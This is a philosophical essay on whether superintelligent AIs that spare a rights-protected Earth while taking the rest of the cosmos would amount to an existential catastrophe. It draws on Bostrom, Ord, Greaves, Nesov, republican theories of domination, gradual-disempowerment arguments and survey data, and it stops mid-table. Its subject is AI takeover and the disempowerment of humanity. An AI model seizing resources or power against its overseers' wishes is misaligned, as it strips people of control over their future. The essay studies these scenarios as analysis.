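In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts with the simplest definition, "the extinction of the human species". She objects that humans will die out eventually whatever happens, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Even that might not be one if humanity's successors, which could be AIs, had the same intelligence and sentience. She therefore revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

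The AIs taking the stars is not a catastrophe on either version, because people survive it. But suppose the AIs aren't sentient, Earth becomes too hot in a billion years, and its inhabitants have nowhere else to go. Sentient life from Earth would then end some 100 trillion years before the stars burn out, which sounds premature. It would still be odd to say that the catastrophe happened only then. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, discuss a similar case, in which an inescapable totalitarian regime rules Earth for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. They think most of the damage was done when the regime took control, since something would eventually have wiped out humanity after that.

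### Lost potential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) uses a broader definition, which includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Bostrom's 2013 version refers to its potential for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters here because AIs built on Earth are themselves Earth-originating intelligent life, and in this scenario they fill billions of galaxies. If potential meant only the ability to spread and build things, they would have fulfilled nearly all of it. But if they build only machines for calculating pi, hardly any of that development is desirable.

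Bostrom sorts existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". If the AIs spared Earth but used the rest of the universe for worthless projects, the outcome would be closest to a shriek, in which some form of advanced civilisation arises but achieves very little of what was possible and desirable. One of his examples of a shriek is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into anything more advanced. The spared-Earth outcome might not fit that description, because the AIs could leave people free to enhance themselves.

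Bostrom admits that these judgements depend on what is desirable, a question he leaves open. He observes that if a large part of what makes a future good is that people alive today get to enjoy it, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone now alive would have died. By the same standard, a spared Earth with a cure for ageing could be quite a good result.

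In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. He counts any new kinds of moral agents that humans create as part of humanity.

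It isn't clear whether the AIs in the scenario would be moral agents. They respect rights, but a machine can follow a rule without grasping the reasons for it. If they are moral agents and do something valuable with the galaxies, then humanity in Ord's sense has kept its potential. If they aren't, humanity may have lost its potential even though the universe is full of good things. Convergence Analysis similarly accepts that, in theory, an existential catastrophe might not be bad at all, because moral agents unrelated to humans, such as aliens, might make good use of the resources instead.

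### Lost value

Greaves also considers definitions based on the amount of value lost. One defines an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could be certain at the time whether the AIs' expansion was such an event, because that depends on what humans would otherwise have done. It was one if they would have settled the galaxies, but if they would have wiped themselves out a century later, the AIs may have saved them.

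Another version uses expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Let *E* be the expected value of the future before an event, *E*꜀ its expected value if the event happens, and *E*ₓ its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*꜀ > *α*(*E* − *E*ₓ).

Here *α* is whatever counts as a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks that 50% would also be reasonable.

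Let extinction score 0 and a flourishing cosmos 1. Suppose that without the AIs' expansion, humanity would have a probability *p* of reaching the flourishing cosmos and would otherwise go extinct, so the expected value *E* is *p*. If the spared-Earth outcome scores *s*, the fraction of expected value lost is 1 − *s*/*p*. On the linear view, *s* is 10⁻¹⁷ if the AIs' projects are worthless, so the loss exceeds 90% if *p* is above 10⁻¹⁶. On the bounded view that gives a spared Earth 0.8, the loss cannot exceed 20%.

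Definitions based on potential depend on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, it may never fall, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. The AIs might one day hand over the galaxies, however unlikely that is. Greaves rejects this reading because it might not count even extinction as a catastrophe, since random quantum fluctuations could conceivably reassemble humanity. She also rejects defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity behaves as well as possible, since permanent dictatorships are catastrophes partly because people don't behave that well.

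On this last reading, whether humanity has lost its potential in the spared-Earth outcome depends, strangely, on whether "humanity" includes the AIs. If it means only humans, they have lost their potential, because even perfect behaviour would probably not get them the galaxies. If it includes the AIs, perfect behaviour would mean that the AIs put the galaxies to good use, so humanity would have kept its potential but wasted it.

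The table assumes a linear view and a reasonable chance that humans would otherwise have settled the cosmos. "Valuable" means the AIs use the galaxies about as well as a flourishing human civilisation would.

| An existential catastrophe is... | AI projects worthless | AI projects valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No |
| Lost potential for desirable development (Bostrom) | Yes | No |
| Lost potential of humanity (Ord) | Yes | No if the AIs are moral agents, otherwise arguably yes |
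| Value lost after the fact (Greaves) | Yes, if humans would have settled the cosmos | No |
| Expected value lost (Greaves) | Yes | No |
| Best possible future lost (Greaves) | No | No |
| Expected value lost, assuming humanity behaves perfectly (Greaves) | Yes, unless humanity includes the AIs | No |

Bostrom's answer changes because the AIs are Earth-originating intelligent life, so their projects, if valuable, would fulfil the potential of such life. This assumes that AIs with alien goals can produce desirable results. Ord's answer changes fully only if the AIs are moral agents.

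The three changes in Greaves's rows depend on how much value is produced, regardless of who produces it. The value the AIs create counts towards the value of humanity's future because nobody would have built them if humanity had already died out. Greaves notes that even a takeover by non-sentient AI that wiped out humanity might not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create huge numbers of beings with good lives.

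If the AIs instead filled galaxies with suffering, *s* could be negative, and the loss would then exceed 100%.

### When the loss happens and whether it is permanent

Suppose the AIs launched their craft in secret and people found out ten years later. People would then greatly lower their estimate of the future's value, but it would be odd to call the news itself the catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by considering only what an event would cause. Learning of the launch doesn't cause the launch, so only the launch itself could count as the catastrophe.

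Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to think it would be. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are far apart and hard to target, and defenders could put up dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever got a star first might therefore keep it indefinitely.

There might be a small chance, say 1%, that the AIs would later give most of the galaxies to humans. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition is hard to apply to such cases. Losing 99% of one's prospects seems to be a catastrophe, but the loss doesn't seem permanent if humanity later recovers. If a catastrophe is defined as a large loss of expected value, the AIs' expansion is one, and losing any hope of getting the galaxies back would be another. If the AIs did return them, that would be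 an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

### Humans as giant pandas

MacAskill and Assadi classify a scenario very close to the spared-Earth outcome as an existential catastrophe. In it, a misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as humans have conserved giant pandas.

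A side constraint makes the humans in the spared-Earth outcome safer than pandas, but it adds nothing to the value of what happens in other galaxies. The panda comparison therefore fits the scenario if the AIs' projects are worthless and the linear view is right. On the bounded view that gives Earth alone a score of 0.8, the future would be very valuable, and the comparison would show only that humans had lost power.

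### Maxipok and Dichotomy

The panda example leads MacAskill and Assadi to ask why people who care about the long-term future should worry only about drastic losses. Bostrom had proposed that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule *Maxipok*.

Suppose engineers can't give a superintelligence human goals, but can make it respect human rights instead of killing everyone. On a linear view, both outcomes are existential catastrophes if the AI's projects are worthless. Maxipok therefore gives the engineers no reason to add the constraint, even though doing so would save eight billion people and allow 10¹⁸ future lives. Someone who follows Maxipok could still want the constraint for other reasons, since the rule covers only the impartial good.

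MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and let a catastrophe be worth zero. If an action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the total gain is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures that avoid it. In their example, governments can eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming an authoritarian world government that makes all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. With *K*₀ set at 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05. Maxipok favours forming the world government, although doing so does more harm than good.

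Maxipok would still be a good guide if the second term were always small. This would follow from an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*, which is that futures are either near-worthless or near-best and no action can move them anywhere else. They discuss three arguments for it.

One view is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal. But an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. If superintelligences left humans only Earth, even people who built an ideal society there could not expand beyond it.

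If there is a low limit on how good a future can be, most futures in which humanity survives come close to it. Futures could still range from good to terrible, though, if there is no limit on how bad they can be.

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, which would make every other future nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

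### Dividing the cosmos

Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups could each control some of the galaxies. Suppose that humans use theirs in the best way and the AIs waste theirs. On a linear view, the future then has half its possible value if humans get half the galaxies, and a tenth if they get a tenth. Depending on the human share, the future's value could be anywhere between near-worthless and near-best. Shares such as a tenth or a half are therefore exceptions to Dichotomy on the linear view, but the spared-Earth outcome is not, because 10⁻¹⁷ of the possible value is near-worthless.

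A rule that depends on a threshold, such as Maxipok, can lead to poor choices. Suppose that humanity would otherwise have been certain to settle the whole cosmos, and that a loss of more than 90% is a catastrophe. Raising humanity's share of the galaxies from 9% to 11% would then prevent a catastrophe, while raising it from 11% to 99% would not, even though the first increase adds only two percentage points of value and the second adds 88. Maxipok would favour a guaranteed 11% over an even chance of 9% or 100%, although the gamble would give humans 54.5% on average.

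Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, drew several objections on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom had offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. The commenter also found a weaker version of Dichotomy plausible, in which most permanent changes that move civilisation away from the best outcomes leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had, even if an equal division of the universe is an exception. On the linear view, leaving humans only Earth fits this weaker version.

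Another commenter suggested that dividing the cosmos among very many groups would support Dichotomy, because the differences between them would average out. Suppose that each group has an equal share and an independent 50% chance of using it well. The standard deviation of the share put to good use is about 16 percentage points with ten groups, but only 0.05 points with a million. With a million groups, almost every such future would therefore be about equally good, and surviving until the division would matter most. But AIs that are copies of one another would probably make the same choices, so a million of them would behave more like a single group.

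MacAskill and Assadi also respond to the argument that we should focus on catastrophes because the effects of everything else fade over time. They say this would at most justify trying to ensure that a civilisation descended from humanity survives. By that standard, the spared-Earth outcome would be a complete success, because the AIs' civilisation would survive for as long as any could. They also doubt that other effects fade, since AIs could enforce laws indefinitely and whoever settled a star might hold it forever. They recommend working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. On the linear view, 0.1% would be about 20 million galaxies if humans could otherwise expect the whole cosmos. One of their suggestions is a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space.

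### Choosing what to compare it with

Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares an outcome with the most optimistic future humanity could have had, so failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. A definition based on expected value instead compares the outcome with what people could reasonably have expected, so the same outcome could count as a catastrophe under some expectations and not others.

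Christiano guesses that unaligned AIs would recover about a quarter of the value at stake, so the spared-Earth outcome scores 0.25 on the linear view. If humanity had a 90% chance of a flourishing cosmos and would otherwise have gone extinct, the AIs' expansion destroys 72% of the expected value. That is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss, but not if it is 90%. If the chance was 40%, the loss is about 38%, which is below both thresholds. If it was 10%, the expected value rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and the expansion is an existential eucatastrophe.

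Whether the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on whether it involves an event. Humans who never left the solar system would lose the same galaxies as humans whose AIs took them. Greaves suggests it is more natural to call settling space a eucatastrophe than to call never settling it a catastrophe, because never settling it isn't an event.

People making a practical decision should compare the options they actually have. If they are deciding whether to build superintelligent AIs, they should compare the likely result with the future they could expect without them, including the risk that humanity would die out for some other reason. If someone is going to build the AIs anyway and the only choice is whether to make them respect human rights, the alternative may be extinction, and the spared-Earth outcome is then a very large gain. People negotiating for a share before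 the AIs have sent out their craft should compare it with the other divisions they might obtain. The flourishing cosmos is a good measure of how much is at stake while people still have some chance of reaching it, but it is no longer an option once the AIs have taken the galaxies for good.

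## Whether humans kept safe but powerless have lost something more

Someone who thinks losing the galaxies matters little could still object to the spared-Earth outcome, because the people in it would depend on superintelligences they couldn't control. How serious this objection is depends on what people have lost power over.

Humans might have power over their own affairs, such as their laws, farms and families; over their neighbours, meaning some way to stop the AIs from harming Earth; or over the wider future, including what happens in other galaxies.

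The side constraint mostly protects people's power over their own affairs, since AIs that respect rights can't dictate a country's laws or a family's religion. The main exception is self-defence, which might let the AIs forbid people to build a rival superintelligence. The constraint also limits what the AIs may do to Earth, but nobody on Earth could enforce it, so it gives people no power over the AIs. It also gives people no say over the wider future.

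### Nesov's case for calling it a loss

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov expects humans to survive partly because AIs learn from human writing. That training, or a partly successful attempt to give AIs human values, might make them care slightly about people, which Nesov thinks would be enough for humans to survive. If the AIs could also stop their own values from drifting, this concern would last indefinitely. Nesov notes that the species now at risk of extinction are those that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that humans would not.

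In one rough guess, Nesov put the chance of extinction at about 20%, the chance that humans get a significant part of the cosmic endowment at perhaps 2%, and the chance of futures that warp humanity in ways people would reject on reflection at about 1%. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. In another rough guess, Nesov put extinction at 15% to 30% and gave permanent disempowerment about 90% of the rest, which is 63% to 77% overall.

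For Nesov, the loss is a limit on what people can become. A mind needs matter and energy to run on. It can't spread across several stars without becoming very slow, because a signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest one. The most powerful fast minds would therefore each use the resources around a single star. If eight billion people divided all of Earth's sunlight equally, each would have about 20 megawatts. An AI with a star like the Sun would have nearly 20 billion billion times as much. People might learn to enhance themselves just as the AIs had, but they would run out of energy long before they caught up. Nesov thinks superintelligences could fix almost anything else wrong with human life with few resources, but lifting this limit would take resources they wanted for themselves.

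Nesov complains that people often treat this future as a win. It resembles ordinary life, in which people die within a century or so and never affect the distant future. But this future would look very different to someone who might otherwise live for trillions of years and become superintelligent. Nesov's test is whether each person ends up with at least a star, or the equivalent in computing power. On this test, it makes no difference whether the AIs took the rest by force, bought it or found it unclaimed.

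One reader replied that it would be no tragedy if AIs used 90% of the galaxy for alien purposes while humans flourished on the other 10%. Nesov answered that the AIs would not give humans 10%, or even 1%, just because humans were there first.

### How little power most people have now

The opposing case is that hardly anyone has ever had the power that Nesov wants humans to keep. One shopper's purchases don't move prices, and one vote almost never decides an election. Scientists and companies develop new technology without asking the people whose jobs it will change. Even parents have only moderate influence over their children's beliefs. Yet most people are reasonably happy and find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies. Very few of them want to control distant galaxies, so it may not matter much to them if AIs replace the bankers, officials and engineers who make the big decisions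 today.

European aristocrats are an encouraging example. They have lost most of their political power, but they live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine, electricity and air travel. Few people would choose to rule an eighteenth-century estate if it meant a serious risk of dying of smallpox.

These examples suggest that a person can live well without much power, but they don't show that humanity as a whole would lose nothing by giving it up, because small shares of power add up. In a country with ten million voters, each has about a ten-millionth of the say, but together they can remove a government. In the spared-Earth outcome, people would have no say over the galaxies even if all eight billion of them agreed. Unlike humans in that outcome, the aristocrats' descendants share in the power that their families once monopolised, because they can vote, stand for office and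 start companies.

Nesov's test is demanding. If people need a star each to count as empowered, then by that standard every emperor in history was disempowered. The limit on growth is a loss only for people who would want to become much larger minds, and even they would lose little if there is a low ceiling on how good a life can be. But the limit would be permanent. People who are content with Earth may have descendants who are not, and the AIs would already control the stars by then.

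### Freedom and the kind master

A view of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome explains why dependence might be bad even if nothing bad ever comes of it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines domination as being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices more or less at will. It gives the example of an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. The workers can speak freely only because the employer allows it. Domination matters most when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, speaking, moving house and making contracts.

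The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with slaves whose well-meaning master usually leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns how to keep the master in a good mood becomes freer still. On the republican view, they remain unfree for as long as they have a master. In 1769, Joseph Priestley made the same point about Britain's lightly governed American colonies. He thought a Parliament that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last one.

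Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* extends this to whole peoples, who should be free from domination by other states, international agencies and multinational corporations. The spared-Earth outcome would put all of humanity in the position of a weak state beside a very strong one. Wood's *Republican International Relations* argues that people in weak states may be able to escape domination only if all states become equally powerful or all accept a global sovereign that protects the weak. Neither option would be available to humans. They could not match the AIs' power, and a sovereign strong enough to restrain the AIs could dominate humans just as easily.

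Robert Sparrow has applied Pettit's theory to superintelligence and concluded that even a friendly one would make humans unfree, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck points out that the same argument would give people a reason to hope there is no God, however good God might be. Luck imagines a future in which people corrupted by luxury decide to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In that future, an AI that could overrule them would be better than one that could not. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while leaving a good guardian able to stop grave wrongs.

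That defence applies to a guardian with good values, but the AIs in the spared-Earth outcome have alien goals. A side constraint forbids them from violating rights but gives them no reason to rescue victims. Humans would live under a guardian's power and might get none of the benefits.

### A constraint that the AIs cannot abandon

The AIs in this scenario never violate human rights, but whether they could depends on what stops them. If they could drop the constraint whenever they liked, they would resemble the kind master. But perhaps they are built so that they can never choose a plan that violates anyone's rights.

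Pettit draws a distinction that supports calling humans free in that case. An existing agent that could interfere with you if it decided to dominates you, however unlikely it is to act. If such an agent might merely appear one day, you should worry according to how probable that is, but nobody dominates you yet. If the AIs cannot choose to violate rights, humans face only the possibility that the constraint will fail or that an AI without it will arrive. Pettit also holds that an agent that doesn't know it has the means to interfere lacks the power to do so, which makes power depend on an agent's mind as well as its strength.

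Sparrow accepts something similar. In his view, an AI that had no wish to harm humans would still make them unfree, because it could harm them if it wanted to. But he thinks humans could stay free if the AI's design made it unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence, or that something with built-in limits on what it can want would be an agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

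Whether an unbreakable constraint is enough for freedom also depends on what makes power arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts. On the first, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone knows about. An unbreakable constraint would meet this standard better than any human law, if people knew about it. The second account requires the people affected by the power to control it. Humans would not control the AIs, so this account is much less reassuring for them.

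Republicans who insist on popular control also face a difficulty. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen 2023) explains that Pettit wants institutions to make interference impossible, not just improbable. But police, judges and officials run those institutions, and citizens must trust them. Public oversight works only while people stay vigilant, and norms of vigilance can change. If freedom requires protection that doesn't depend on anyone's will, no society has ever been free. An AI that could not violate rights might offer more security than the best constitution.

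Even so, the constraint would leave the AIs many decisions to make, such as how much risk is acceptable near Earth, whether a human laboratory is dangerous enough to justify self-defence, and who owns an asteroid that a human company has started to mine. Republicans usually want those who make such decisions to give public reasons, and citizens to have an impartial place to appeal. The AIs could provide both. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to overrule a superintelligence is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change their mandates, and sometimes do. Redesigning an institution doesn't remove domination that comes from a gap in ability.

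Distance wouldn't remove the domination either. The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought it absurd that a forgotten Soviet general in Ukraine, who kept some nuclear missiles as a hobby, could make people unfree on the other side of the world. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that conclusion, because the general has real, unsupervised power over everyone within range, even if he never uses it and they have never heard of him. The example shows that institutions have failed to control dangerous weapons. AIs in a remote galaxy that had no interest in Earth could also dominate it if they were free to attack. People could not disarm these AIs, though they can hope to disarm a general.

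Distance matters much more if the complaint is about inferiority. According to Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks people's main claim is against being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. This can happen only between individual, natural persons who deal with each other, and it is less objectionable when they meet rarely or can easily get away. AIs that never contacted Earth would not make humans inferior in this sense, even if they ruled every other planet.

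### Losing influence without any violation

Humans could also lose power on Earth itself without anyone violating their rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI tried to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army and police. If AIs did all this work, people could still vote, boycott and strike, but strikes would have little force because nobody would need the strikers' labor.

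Competition would push each institution to take decisions away from humans. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so would fall behind others. Using one institution to fix another could backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money, but the government would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

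They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while most of the economy shifts to purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Both are predictions based on incentives, and nobody has yet observed an economy that doesn't need human workers. But the argument about being needed also helps answer the claim that ordinary people are already powerless, because every worker benefits from the difficulty of replacing workers as a whole, even though any one of them is easy to replace.

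A side constraint would not prevent any of this, because a company can replace its staff with AIs, a voter can take an AI's advice, and a farmer can sell to the highest bidder without violating anyone's rights. In the spared-Earth outcome, what people now own is safe from theft, but they might choose to sell it. If AIs could buy land, they might come to own most of Earth honestly, much as Carlsmith's paperclip-makers came to own most of the future.

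Humans would probably keep more control over their own affairs if the AIs stayed away, because human institutions would still need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Hanson and Grace favour mixing with the AIs, since AIs are less likely to rob a group that doesn't stand out. So mixing might make people's property safer but reduce their influence. If the AIs cannot violate rights, people have less need for that protection, and separation looks better.

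### Peoples who lived beside a stronger power

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, are in a position close to that of humans on a spared Earth. In 1880, a British expedition took six of them to Port Blair, where the two adults soon died. Since 1956, Indian law has protected the indigenous peoples of the Andaman and Nicobar Islands by restricting outsiders' access to their land. After the 2004 tsunami, an islander aimed arrows at an Indian helicopter that had come to look for survivors. In November 2018, islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. The authorities left his body on the island and prosecuted none of the islanders.

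The Sentinelese run their own affairs almost completely, but they have no say over India or the wider world. Their safety depends on a policy that India could change, whereas the AIs' constraint is supposed to be permanent. In other ways they are better off than humans would be. Many people in India and elsewhere argue on their behalf, and they belong to the same species as the people who govern them. If the AIs had alien goals, perhaps none of them would take the humans' side. The islanders also clearly seem to want outsiders to stay away, while many people on Earth would want to reach the stars.

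In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States guaranteed the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Great Sioux Reservation, which included the Black Hills. The treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any agreement to give up land. An army expedition found gold in the Black Hills in 1874, and Congress took the area in 1877, although only about a tenth of the men had signed. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

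This case shows how much it matters whether a stronger party needs consent or can just pay afterwards. It doesn't predict how the AIs would behave, because by assumption they would never break their promise to get gold. The Sioux also lost land they already held, while humans would lose stars none of them had visited. But the Sioux could at least sue in an American court and win, whereas humans might have no court to turn to if they disagreed with the AIs about what a right required.

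A people can also keep its culture alive while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous peoples in North America, with the help of modern technology, now produce more elaborate traditional art and share their knowledge more widely than before, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture on a spared Earth might flourish in the same way without mattering to anyone else. The comparison understates the loss in one respect, since Indigenous people can vote, hold office and influence the culture around them.

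The American colonies are the hopeful case. Parliament imposed a stamp tax on the colonists in 1765. It repealed the tax the next year but declared that it could make laws for them "in all cases whatsoever". The colonists rebelled in 1775, and Britain recognised their independence in 1783. They succeeded because, with French help, they were strong enough to inflict more losses than Britain would accept, and humans could not do that to superintelligences.

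### Giving power up by choice

People might also hand power to AIs voluntarily. Whether they remain free depends partly on whether they can take it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she begs for a drink and he refuses, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can get the key back tomorrow. People who let AIs run a power grid or a hospital could similarly keep the ability to take back control, but if they let AIs take the galaxies, they could not get them back.

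AIs could spare Earth and take the rest of the universe without asking anyone. Even if a few companies or governments agreed to this, everyone else would share the loss without having consented. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but it would still bind the people who voted no and everyone born later.

Nesov thinks humans don't need to make such a choice soon. They could wait a thousand years before building superintelligence and still have almost all of the cosmos to gain. On Ord's figures, about 3,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would become unreachable in that time. Some people would rather hurry, because humanity might destroy itself in the meantime. Nesov replies that humanity itself would create almost all the existential risks over such a period, and that a world able to agree to wait could probably prevent those too. People alive now would find the wait harder to accept, because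 they might die without treatments that a superintelligence could have found.

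## What surveys show about how people judge such futures

Psychologists have run several experiments on how bad people think it would be to lose humanity's long-term future, and on whether they think a larger population of happy people is better than a smaller one. None includes a scenario in which AIs leave people unharmed but take the rest of the universe. They do test some of the judgements that underlie verdicts on that outcome, including whether it is a loss if happy people never come into existence.

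### Extinction and near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes, adapted from Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone who picks the second must care about something besides the number of deaths, such as the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

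In the basic version, only 23% of a British sample picked the second difference. Other participants saw one of four variations. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, the "utopia" version, survivors of the 80% catastrophe would eventually recover and enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The British sample had 1,251 people across all versions. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran a shorter form with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows how many picked the second difference, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

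| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The sterility version is closest to the spared-Earth outcome, because nobody dies and the main loss is the people who would have been born. This version doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, but the increase among Americans was small enough to be due to chance.

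The utopia version had the largest effect, so many people seem to mind losing a very good future once someone describes it to them. But the description doesn't mention other planets, and people on a spared Earth could also live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. Participants may therefore have been valuing something the AIs would leave to humanity. The utopia version also says that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which would survive if the AIs spared Earth.

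Researchers could use the same method to study the spared-Earth outcome directly by asking people to compare extinction, a flourishing Earth and a flourishing cosmos. Anyone who saw a greater difference between the first two than between the last two would in effect be giving a flourishing Earth more than half the value of a flourishing cosmos.

### Reasons for thinking extinction bad

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese people for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About two-thirds said that human extinction within the next century would be bad, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were that extinction would wipe out all human progress, that it would violate a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer.

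Most of this would not happen if the AIs spared Earth. Nobody would die in a catastrophe, human achievements would survive, and later generations could live safely. People who object to extinction for these reasons might call the outcome a success. But some might think protecting future generations includes leaving them room to expand.

Participants also gave extinction much less priority than a linear view would. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society to work on, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another American sample, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%, but the median participant thought the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became society's top priority. On a linear view, a far smaller chance would be enough, because the whole cosmos is at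 stake.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, some participants were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't raise the priority participants gave extinction over other issues. In the second, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying an event's probability by its stakes didn't change priorities either.

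The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. If so, telling people how many galaxies the AIs would take might do little to make them want to prevent the loss. It could still change how bad they thought the loss was, since a few sentences about utopia greatly affected the judgements that Schubert and colleagues measured.

### Adding one happy person

On a person-affecting view, the AIs do no harm by preventing happy people from existing in other galaxies. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether people agree that creating a happy person has no value. They asked 157 Americans to imagine adding one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, the average rating was 5.1 for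 adding the happy person and 3.1 for adding the unhappy one. Participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad, which also conflicts with the asymmetric view.

These answers suggest that many people would see some loss if the people of a flourishing cosmos never existed. But the value they place on an extra person seems to depend on how many people already exist. In a second experiment, with 369 Americans, adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.6, while adding one to a world of ten billion scored 4.7. This resembles a bounded view, although it would also fit a concern for average happiness, since one person barely changes the average of ten billion. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The psychology of population ethics* suggested that people might answer differently if a world seemed really full, with perhaps 100 billion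 inhabitants.

Other evidence is weaker. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, the average answer was 4.5 on a similar scale. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the later research for the Unjournal, expects people's views to depend heavily on which other populations they could choose. For example, someone who would add one happy person to an empty world might not care whether humans fill a billion galaxies.

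### Large civilisations

An experiment by Caviola and colleagues comes closer to the choice between one planet and many. About 400 Americans compared pairs of happy civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortages or overcrowding. One civilisation in each pair was ten times as large as the other. On a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger civilisation and 4 no preference, the averages were:

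| Population sizes | Average preference |
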